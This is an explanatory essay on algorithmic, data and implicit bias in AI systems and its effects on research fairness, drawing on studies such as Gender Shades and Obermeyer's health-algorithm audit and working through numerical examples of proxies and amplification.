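# Algorithmic, data and implicit bias in AI systems, and their effect on the fairness of research

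## What does it mean to call an AI system biased?

Bias in an AI system is a systematic skew in its data, its workings or its outputs. The skews that draw most attention affect some social groups differently from others. A program that ranks job applicants may score women below equally qualified men, and a program that analyses faces may make far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on other people. Researchers have studied such cases since at least the 1990s, but the word "bias" already had several meanings. Statisticians use it to mean an error that does not average out, lawyers use it to mean prejudgement, and engineers use it to mean a setting that every learning program needs. Much of the argument over whether a system is biased comes from people using the word in different senses. Researchers can find a skew by measurement, but measurement alone cannot establish whether the skew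 is unfair.

### How a model learns from examples

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule from examples instead of following one written by hand. Suppose a medical team wants to review every published trial of a blood-pressure drug. Its database search returns 20,000 papers, too many to read, so the team builds a tool to screen them. The team gathers a few thousand papers that earlier reviewers sorted. For each paper, it records features, such as the words of the abstract, the journal and the authors' country, and a label: 1 if the reviewers kept the paper, 0 if they threw it out. A computer then searches for a rule that turns features into labels. This search is called training, and the resulting rule is called the model.

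Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write the search as a minimisation. Among some permitted family of functions f, training picks the one for which

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

comes out smallest, where xᵢ stands for the features of paper i and yᵢ for its label. The labels are the only truth in this formula. If the earlier reviewers threw out good papers from little-known hospitals, a model that repeats their mistake scores well. The permitted family matters too. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, and most of them merely memorise it, so the designer has to prefer some functions to others in advance. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980. The usual name now is inductive bias, and without it a model cannot cope with papers that were not in its training set.

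Before using the model, developers test it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. A model of this sort usually gives each paper a score between 0 and 1, so they also set a threshold, which is the minimum score a paper needs for a human to read it.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also learns by prediction, but it needs no hand-made labels at first because it predicts the next piece of text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, picking up grammar, facts and whatever people habitually write about one another. In post-training, developers adjust it to be helpful and acceptable, for instance by rewarding some answers over others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.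 A review team can now ask an LLM whether each abstract meets the criteria instead of building its own screener. The team then takes on skews from data it never collected and from adjustments it usually cannot inspect.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, on which law or custom commonly bars discrimination. Mathematically, these characteristics are no different from any others. As Hellström and colleagues point out, a bank's model that turns down people with very low incomes performs the same operation as one that turns down an ethnic group, though most societies accept the first rule and condemn the second. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes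 two forms of discrimination that are illegal under American law. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse than similar people because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data rarely solves the problem, because other variables carry information about it. These variables are called proxies. An area code or a hairstyle, for example, can be a proxy for race. In 2015 Amazon tried to build a model for screening résumés without giving it the applicants' sex. Hilde Weerts, in the textbook chapter *Algorithmic Fairness*, recounts that the model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The paper-screening tool has the same weakness.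 If the team removes the authors' country, itself a rough proxy for their ethnic or national origin, journal titles, hospital names and turns of phrase will still reveal it.

Labels can be proxies as well. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) treat most features and labels as proxies for something nobody can observe directly, such as a credit score for creditworthiness or an arrest for a crime. This causes problems when the proxy is more accurate for one group than for another. Where police patrol a minority neighbourhood more heavily, the same amount of crime produces more arrests, and a model trained on arrests will overestimate the risk posed by its residents. In the screening tool, an earlier reviewer's decision to keep a paper is a proxy for the paper's relevance.

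### Error and injustice

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are standards. An estimate that misses the true population value in a consistent direction has a statistical bias. A judgement that departs from a moral norm has a moral bias. Something can be biased by one standard but not by another. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares differ from the share of women in the general population. Whether either imbalance is unjust can't be determined from employment statistics alone, because it depends on how the imbalance came about and how jobs ought to be distributed.

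On this definition, bias can be harmless or even useful. Statisticians often choose a biased estimator because its results vary less between small samples, which makes it more reliable overall. A developer might train a model for allocating health care on data that deliberately misrepresent the present population, so that the model's decisions do not prolong an existing injustice. Missing a relevant trial harms a review more than reading an irrelevant one does, so a sensible team sets the screening tool's threshold low, deliberately biasing it towards keeping too many papers.

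Danks and London argue that no system can be unbiased by every standard at once. Suppose that sex correlates with a trait that predicts job performance, and that an employer may legitimately consider this trait but nobody can measure it. Using sex as a stand-in seems to break a moral norm, but ignoring it makes the employer's model less accurate. Danks and London decline to say which choice is right.

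Not everyone accepts such a neutral definition. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems and argued that analysing bias is inherently normative, because it involves judging some behaviour harmful. Yet 32% of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for their work, and 16% gave a vague motive or none. The disagreement over definitions matters less in practice than it might seem. Danks and London want a critic to name the standard, and Blodgett and colleagues also want the critic to name the harm and the people who suffer it. Readers cannot check an accusation of bias that includes none of these.

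The choice of standard needs the most care when the standard itself is biased. Many of the competing statistical tests of fairness compare a model's outputs with recorded labels. Hellström and colleagues observe that when those labels are people's prejudiced decisions, a model can pass perfectly, which shows only that it is no more biased than the world that produced the labels. To show more than that, a tester needs some idea of how the world should be.

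### Sorting biases by their source

The remedy for a skew depends on its cause, so several authors have classified biases by where they arise. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, sets out an early and influential scheme with three categories. Preexisting bias comes from society, including the designers' own attitudes, and exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the system's own constraints, such as limited hardware, or from the attempt to turn human judgements into numbers. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers planned for.

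Suresh and Guttag cut the process more finely, into seven sources:

- Historical bias is in the world already and would survive perfect measurement. Word statistics drawn from news and web pages tie "nurse" to women.
- Representation bias comes from thin coverage of some group. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, were taken in the United States and 1% in China.
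- Measurement bias lies in the choice of poor or uneven proxies.
- Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones.
- Learning bias comes from training choices that widen gaps in performance. Compressing a model, for example, can cost it most accuracy on rare cases.
- Evaluation bias comes from test data that do not resemble the people the system will meet.
- Deployment bias comes from using a system for something other than its purpose, as when a court uses a score meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

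Two hypothetical cases in the same paper show why so many categories are useful. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with records of more women who had heart attacks, and it improves. In the second, a colleague finds that his hiring model underrates women, but adding many more women's résumés changes nothing. The paper describes data as passing through a sampling step s, which picks cases from a population, and a measurement step t, which turns the real quality Y into a recorded label Y′. Collecting more cases changes s, but the hiring model's fault was in t. Its labels were ratings by people who underrated women, and the new résumés came with the same kind of rating.

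Schwartz and colleagues instead divide bias into three types in their NIST scheme. Systemic bias results from the procedures and norms of institutions and needs no conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias stems from unrepresentative samples and errors in processing. Human bias covers mistakes in thinking by the people who build a system and those who read its output. They included institutions and people because, in their view, developers had concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked other sources of bias.

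For most purposes, two broad categories are enough. Data bias is skew already present in the examples, measurements or labels that a system learns from. Algorithmic bias is skew added or increased by how the system is built, trained or used. The published schemes correspond roughly to these two categories as follows.

| Scheme | Data bias | Algorithmic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | preexisting | technical; emergent |
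| Danks and London | training data | focus (which information the model uses); processing; transfer to a new context; misinterpretation of outputs |
| Suresh and Guttag | historical; representation; measurement | aggregation; learning; evaluation; deployment |
| Schwartz and colleagues | systemic; unrepresentative samples; prejudice among people who label data | errors in processing; human error in design and use |

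Bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum would call preexisting does not always come from data, because designers can build their own prejudices into a program that learns from none. Whether a fault lies in the data or in the use can also depend on what the designers intended. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained on American roads and used in Britain, where people drive on the left. The fault lies in the use if the makers meant the car for America, but in the data if they meant it for the whole world.

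In a language model, implicit bias means group associations that appear in indirect tasks even though the model's direct answers contradict them. (Schwartz and colleagues use "implicit" for human biases that operate without the person's awareness.) The table has no column for implicit bias because the term describes how a skew appears, whereas data bias and algorithmic bias describe where it came from. One association can therefore fall under all three headings. For example, a model might absorb a stereotype from its pretraining text, and post-training might then train it to reject the stereotype when asked directly, without removing the association.

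### One screening tool, three kinds of bias

In the medical team's tool, data bias could start with the earlier reviewers. Pressed for time, they rejected papers from hospitals they had not heard of, most of them in poorer countries, and those decisions are now the training labels. The training set also contains few papers from poorer countries, so the model has few examples to learn from even where the labels are right.

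Training and use can make the bias worse. The team trains the model for overall accuracy, and mistakes on papers from poorer countries barely affect that figure because such papers are rare. The model's predictions are also less certain for unfamiliar papers, so it gives them middling scores. When the team raises the threshold to save reading time, those papers drop out first, an effect that Hellström and colleagues list as uncertainty bias. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 papers report relevant trials, 70 from rich countries and 30 from poorer ones, and the tool finds 63 of the 70 and 18 of the 30. The team reports that it caught 81% of relevant trials, which is true but hides the difference between 90% for rich countries and 60% for poorer ones.

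The team then replaces the tool with an LLM. When asked directly whether research from Nigerian hospitals deserves less trust, the LLM answers no. The team next runs a paired audit, a test that changes only a person's apparent identity and checks whether the output changes. It submits each abstract twice, once with authors in Lagos and once with the same authors in Boston. The LLM recommends the Boston version more often despite its earlier answer, which is implicit bias. The bias came from pretraining, post-training or the wording of the team's request, and the audit alone cannot show which. The earlier tool's labels and threshold played no part.

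### Harms of allocation and of representation

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguished two kinds of harm that a skew can cause in a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo, and the distinction is still used. Blodgett and colleagues describe an allocational harm as one that arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Later lists include more kinds. *Algorithmic Fairness* adds quality-of-service harm, where a product such as speech recognition works worse for some people, and *ECHO* (2025) includes interpersonal harm, which damages relations between people.

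Representational harms are the harder kind to define precisely. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects in the world. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are behaviours, and the harm is their effect, the further entrenchment of a social hierarchy. A researcher who counts stereotyped sentences has therefore measured the behaviour but still has to show the effect.

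Representational harms can lead to allocative harms, but they do not always do so. *Position is Power* (2025) describes allocative harms as arising when representational problems affect who gets resources. Researchers have often assumed this link without testing it. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A later review, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), found more measures related to allocative harm (198) than to representational harm (104). The two sets of figures do not show a trend, because the later review counted measures for AI systems generally, while the earlier survey counted papers about language.

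The screening tool does both kinds of harm. Authors in poorer countries lose places in the review and the citations that come with them, which is a harm of allocation. Readers see evidence that seems to come almost entirely from rich countries, which is a harm of representation. The tool also damages research outputs, which are the things a study produces or rests on, such as a reference list, a peer review, a dataset or a finding. Here it damages both the list of papers kept for the review and the review's conclusion about the drug. Suppose that all the trials are the same size, and that the drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 10 points in the 70 trials from rich countries and 2 points in the 30 from elsewhere. The average over all 100 trials is 7.6 points, but over the 81 that the tool found it is 8.2, so the review overstates the drug's effect. If the tool had lost the same number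 of trials at random, the average would probably have stayed close to 7.6.

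## How does social prejudice get into the data?

A dataset can carry prejudice even if nobody who built it was prejudiced. The builders may have recorded an unequal world accurately, left some people out, measured the wrong thing, or relied on the judgements of the people who labelled and filtered the material. Collecting more data helps with only some of these faults. It helped the hypothetical heart-attack model but not the hiring model.

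### Records of an unequal world

Even a model trained on a perfectly accurate record of who held which job in 1960 would link doctors with men. Training on text has the same effect. Word embeddings are an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which embeddings trained on one decade's writing reproduced that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities.

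Researchers can rarely check a stereotype against the facts, because people disagree about how to measure traits such as intelligence, but age is easier to measure. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares US census figures, which show no systematic age difference between working women and working men, with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For Google, human coders judged the gender and age group of faces in 657,035 images from searches for 3,495 social categories such as "doctor" and "banker". The women looked younger than the men. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed the men as older.

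The same association turned up in text. In GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the categories most strongly associated with men were also those most strongly associated with old age. The correlation was 0.87, with 1 being perfect. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

The web is therefore a poor record of who works, even though it accurately records what people publish. The age gap among celebrities, however, is real. Guilbeault and colleagues had celebrities' true ages, and the women pictured on IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The researchers think this probably reflects hiring bias and the objectification of women in entertainment. A model trained on all these images would learn the same association between gender and age from both the distorted and the accurate ones, with no way to distinguish them.

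In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model since superseded, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. It made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger than those with male names and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When the model scored the résumés out of 100, it favoured older applicants, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. This difference is small, adding up to 1.2 points over 30 years, and young women scored higher than young men. The test can't show that online pictures and text caused the skew, and the researchers leave the causes to future research.

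Collecting more data from the same web would only estimate the same association more precisely. Developers could correct the age distortion by matching their images to the census, since the true figures are known. They can't correct the celebrity gap this way because the figures are already right, so somebody has to decide what the model should show instead. That decision can go wrong too. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) points out that over-representation also distorts, citing Google's Gemini image generator, which depicted people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

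### Missing and thinly sampled groups

Datasets can leave out or under-represent people in several ways. Suresh and Guttag describe developers who collect data in Boston but use the model in Indianapolis, and hospital records of an infection that include only the patients ill enough to need examining. Even a representative sample can include too few people from a small group. If 5% of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, the model has few examples of pregnancy to learn from. Researchers may need to over-represent a small group deliberately for the model to work well for it.

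The best-known case involves programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* traces the work to Joy Buolamwini's master's research at MIT, which grew out of her own struggles with face-detection systems. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two standard collections of test photographs were lighter-skinned, so they built a new collection balanced by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in the new collection and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

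A failure of that size could go unnoticed in tests on the old collections, just as the screening tool's weaker results for poorer countries were not visible in its overall figure of 81%. Guilbeault and colleagues also found that women looked younger than men in one of the two collections, Adience, so a single dataset can leave out one group and misrepresent another.

*Gender Shades* measured the gap but did not establish its cause, because its test photographs were not the ones the companies had trained on. Later tests give some evidence about the cause. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' programs. All three had released new versions, and error rates on darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned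 women. In the same year, Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST tested a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many programs wrongly matched East Asian faces far more often than Eastern European ones, but several programs developed in China did not. This result is consistent with training data being the cause, but does not prove it.

In *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) describe a study by Manrai and colleagues of a genomic reference database that contained too few people of African ancestry. Because of this shortage, benign genetic variants were misclassified as causes of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle.

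The error arises because geneticists treat a variant's rarity as a clue that it causes disease. A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare disease, so laboratories look up how common it is. Suppose that 2% of people of African ancestry carry a harmless variant and almost nobody else does. If the database includes 20 people of African ancestry, there is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them carries it, so the variant will probably look rare enough to be suspicious. With 300 such people, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

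More data would nearly solve this problem if it came from underrepresented people. Adding a million Europeans to the database would not increase the 20. Underrepresented people may also have good reasons not to contribute their data. Kulkarni and Visweswaran link sparse medical data to the mistrust that followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. They also describe models for reading heart tracings that performed worse for minority patients even with fairly balanced data, because developers had trained them to maximize average accuracy.

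### Spending as a stand-in for illness

A dataset can include everyone and still measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs will get extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such product's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was built to predict. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Software of this kind scored roughly 200 million Americans a year.

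The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored in the top 3%, and it asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients needed to be sicker to get the same score.

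Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias by comparing averages at the same score. If R is the score and H a measure of health, an unbiased score satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

where E[H | R, Black] means the average health of Black patients with score R. The software failed this test. When the researchers replaced health with cost, it roughly passed: in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The software predicted spending well for both groups, but spending meant different things in each. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All of them had insurance, so the authors point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to doctors' treatment of Black patients and those patients' distrust of the health system.

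To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the quantity each model predicted.

| Target of the prediction | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
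| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The more famous figures from the same paper, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a different exercise. The researchers kept the original scores and simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The 46.5% is therefore an estimate of what the share would be without the health gap, and does not come from a retrained model.

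Doctors' discretion corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Selecting the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2%.

More data would hardly have reduced the bias. The manufacturer had already trained the software on a national dataset, and it found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and the training method but predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

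The new target, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy because it includes only conditions that have been diagnosed. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors miss conditions more often in some groups. If that happened at this hospital, even 26.7% may be too low. Laboratory tests and vital signs don't depend on a diagnosis, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

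Inputs can also be poor measures. Kulkarni and Visweswaran report that pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics, so collecting more readings from the same device would repeat the error.

### Human labels and filters

Many labels are opinions. Social media companies train software to detect abuse using posts that paid annotators have marked as offensive or acceptable, and an annotator who doesn't know a dialect may hear ordinary speech as rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators in widely used collections of labelled tweets had more often marked tweets in African American English as toxic, and that models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets by Black authors offensive. In an experiment, the researchers drew some annotators' attention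 to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race, and those annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the skew came from how annotators read them.

Medical labels have a similar weakness. A recorded diagnosis depends on a clinician's judgement and on what tests the clinic can afford, so Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn that recorded disease rates can differ between groups even when the actual rates are the same.

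Developers also filter the text used to pretrain language models. To build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text for training, Google left out every page containing any word on a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also more likely to be removed, including some that were neither offensive nor sexual.

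Newer filters often replace crude word lists with a model trained to judge a page's quality, but this still leaves open whose writing counts as good. In *AboutMe* (2024), Li Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on websites whose creators had described themselves. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by subject matter, and software for identifying languages overlooked English pages from some parts of the world. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Marco Antonio Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters meant to remove harmful text. The filters reduced harmful text but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination rarer in what remained. Developers therefore face a tradeoff between leaving abuse of minorities in the training text and losing writing by and about them.

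Gathering more text does not change this trade-off. At the rates that Dodge and colleagues found, filtering keeps 94 of every 100 pages in white-aligned English and 58 of every 100 in African American English. Doubling the crawl doubles the number of pages kept in each dialect, but the ratio between them stays the same. Collecting more labels from the same annotators has the same limitation. Using different annotators, or giving clearer instructions about dialect, can change the labels.

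### Mixed causes in diagnostic AI

Real systems often combine several of these faults, which makes blame hard to assign. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications published between January 2019 and August 2026. Its clearest figures compare true-positive rates (the share of patients with a condition whom a model correctly flags) in two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The rates differed by 6 to 7 percentage points between the sexes, about 25 to 27 points between age groups, and about 23 to 28 points between racial groups. A gap of 28 points means that, for every 100 patients with the condition in each group, the model misses 28 more in one group than in the other.

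For skin disease, Alluhaibi cites a pooled analysis that used a different measure, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. This probability was 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. Both this analysis and *Gender Shades* grouped people by the Fitzpatrick scale. Other researchers have questioned whether the scale is a valid measure of skin tone, so the groupings may contain errors.

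Alluhaibi also counted the sources of bias that the publications described. Unrepresentative data accounted for 38% of the instances, algorithm design for 21%, labels and annotation for 19%, deployment and feedback for 12%, and gaps in evaluation or reporting for 10%. He warns that these percentages show how often authors report each source, not how much each contributed to the disparities. Some faults are much easier to find than others. Anyone with a dataset's demographic records can count the patients in each group, but exposing a bad label takes a second measure of the truth, such as the laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues had. Labels may therefore cause more of the disparities than 19% suggests. Alluhaibi also screened the titles and extracted the data alone, and nobody repeated the work.

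In one chest X-ray experiment in the review, Jackson, Yan and Malin started with a model whose rate of missed diagnoses differed by about 8.4 percentage points between racial groups. Oversampling, which repeats some existing examples during training, cut the gap by 74.7%, to about 2.1 points, with no material loss of overall accuracy. Adding computer-generated images to the same data cut it by only 10.6%. Oversampling adds no new patients, so most of the gap in that study seems to have come from an imbalance in the training examples rather than a lack of information about the patients the model had served badly.

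## What bias do training and use add to the data's own?

Many AI researchers hold that a model only passes on the skew in its data. The best-known statement of this view came in June 2020, after a program for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He argued that the program had learned from mostly white faces and would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Stinson (2025) recounts the episode and the angry exchange with Timnit Gebru that followed in *Fuck the Algorithm*.

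LeCun has a good case. Changes to the data alone improved both the hypothetical heart-attack model and the hospital software. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* makes the same argument about Amazon's hiring tool, which learned from a workforce that was 60% male overall and 74% male in upper management. The most direct evidence comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, in which Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of people in a public collection of captioned web images. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often it accompanied pictures of women. They then measured how strongly CLIP, which matches images to text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion linked the word to women. Both kinds of model were trained on this or similar data. A straight-line fit from the gender bias in the data predicted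 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias.

That figure measures how well the data predict which words lean male or female in the model, not how far they lean. If a model exactly doubled every skew in its data, the fit would still be 100%, so the figure is not the share of bias for which the data are responsible.

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argues that models can amplify the biases they learn from data, and that some designs do this more than others. She adds that changing the model may be less work than repairing the dataset, because to repair it developers have to know in advance which characteristic will cause trouble and have complete labels for it and all its proxies.

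Stinson adds a case that involved no training data. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then took longer than expected to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the unequal delay.

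### Average error and the smaller group

Training usually minimises total error over all the examples, so a group that supplies more examples has more influence on the result. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients need to recover from an operation. Of 1,000 patients in the data, 900 belong to a group that needs 10 days and 100 to a group that needs 20, but nothing in the records tells the groups apart. The model has to predict the same number of days, m, for everyone, and training picks the m that minimises

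900(m − 10)² + 100(m − 20)².

Suppose a model must make a single prediction for 1,000 people, and the correct figure is 10 days for 900 of them and 20 days for the other 100. Training the model to minimize total squared error gives a prediction of 11 days, which is wrong by one day for the larger group and nine days for the smaller one. Predicting 15 days would be wrong by five days for everybody, but it would raise the total squared error from 9,000 to 25,000.

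Every record in this example is correct, and the model would still predict 11 if it had ten times as many patients in the same proportions. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* accordingly lists a shortage of data about minorities separately from the selection of models that best represent the majority. Repeating the smaller group's records until the groups are equal would move the prediction to 15, making it more accurate for that group but less accurate for the larger one. Recording a variable that distinguishes the groups would let the model predict 10 for one and 20 for the other.

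Some training methods increase bias against small groups. Differential privacy, for instance, limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. During training, it caps how much each example can adjust the model and adds random noise. Examples from a small group tend to need larger adjustments because the model fits them badly, so the cap removes more of their influence. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, most studies have found that differential privacy harms fairness. Recent work suggests that private models can be about as fair as ordinary ones if developers tune the training settings for them instead of reusing those from ordinary models.

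### From a majority to a certainty

Rewarding a model for accuracy can also enlarge a skew. Suppose 60 of every 100 training photographs of people cooking show women, and a new photograph is too dark to show who is cooking. A model that always answers "woman" in such cases will be right 60% of the time. A model that answers "woman" at random 60% of the time matches the data but will be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training for accuracy therefore favours the first model, and a 60/40 split in the data becomes 100/0 in the output.

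Most photographs show who is cooking, which limits how much a model amplifies the skew in its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this amplification in a model that named the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women made up about 66% of the men and women shown cooking in the training data, and 84% in the model's predictions. For "serving", their share rose from 60% to 88%. An activity's existing skew grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by more where it was already strong, but only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

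An LLM can avoid this by drawing its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues still found gender splits close to 100/0. They had four LLMs, all since superseded, write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, with each profile written in a separate conversation. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of workers for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5.

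The gender that dominated a model's descriptions was sometimes the real minority. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the majority in US labour statistics, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. Women are 23% of American chefs, for example, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the four models described. The models also nearly eliminated the gender pay gap. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the models reduced this gap to zero.

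The models' workers were also less racially varied than the real workforce, though the gap was smaller for Gemini. Averaged over occupations and models, Black workers were underrepresented by 9 percentage points and Hispanic workers overrepresented by 17. Gemini's overall racial variety was close to the real figure, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

Image generators have a different pattern. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to produce 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, then used software to classify each person's apparent gender.

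| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18%, depending on the version |
| Social worker | 82% | 22% in version 2.1 |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 31% in the XL version |

The figures suggest that the generators tend to draw a man whatever the job. If they had only exaggerated existing majorities, nearly all the hair stylists would have been women. The share of men did not fall steadily in later versions. It was 77% in the two oldest versions, 81% in the XL version and 70% in version 3 Medium.

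*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), whose tests included OpenAI's GPT Image 1, found that generators showed about 12 percentage points more men in stereotypically male jobs than labour statistics did, which suggests amplification. In stereotypically female jobs, they roughly matched the statistics. The tendency to draw men may therefore be stronger in Stable Diffusion than in generators as a whole.

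All three of these recent audits compare models' outputs with the workforce, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared them with the training data. Online pictures already misrepresent workers (women's ages, for example) before any model is trained on them. So the recent audits show that models exaggerate or distort the world, but they cannot show how much of the distortion was already in the data.

### Why deleting race or sex fails

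Removing the protected attribute before training may not prevent all this if a correlated variable stays in. Suppose a bank has 500 past applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and that it approved 70% of A and 40% of B. Neighbourhood made no difference to those decisions, but 80% of A live in the north of the city and 80% of B live in the south. The bank removes group membership from the data and trains a model on neighbourhood alone.

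| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 400 | 100 |
| Applicants from B | 100 | 400 |
| Past approvals | 280 + 40 = 320 | 70 + 160 = 230 |
| Model's score | 64% | 46% |

The model has learned to rate northerners as better applicants, although neighbourhood never mattered. Members of A now score 60.4% on average and members of B 49.6%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10.8, which is the old gap multiplied by the square of the correlation between group and neighbourhood (0.6² × 30).

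This apparent progress disappears when the bank turns scores into decisions. If it approves everyone who scores above 50%, it accepts all applicants from the north and none from the south. It then approves 80% of A and 20% of B, a gap of 60 points, which is twice the gap in its own records.

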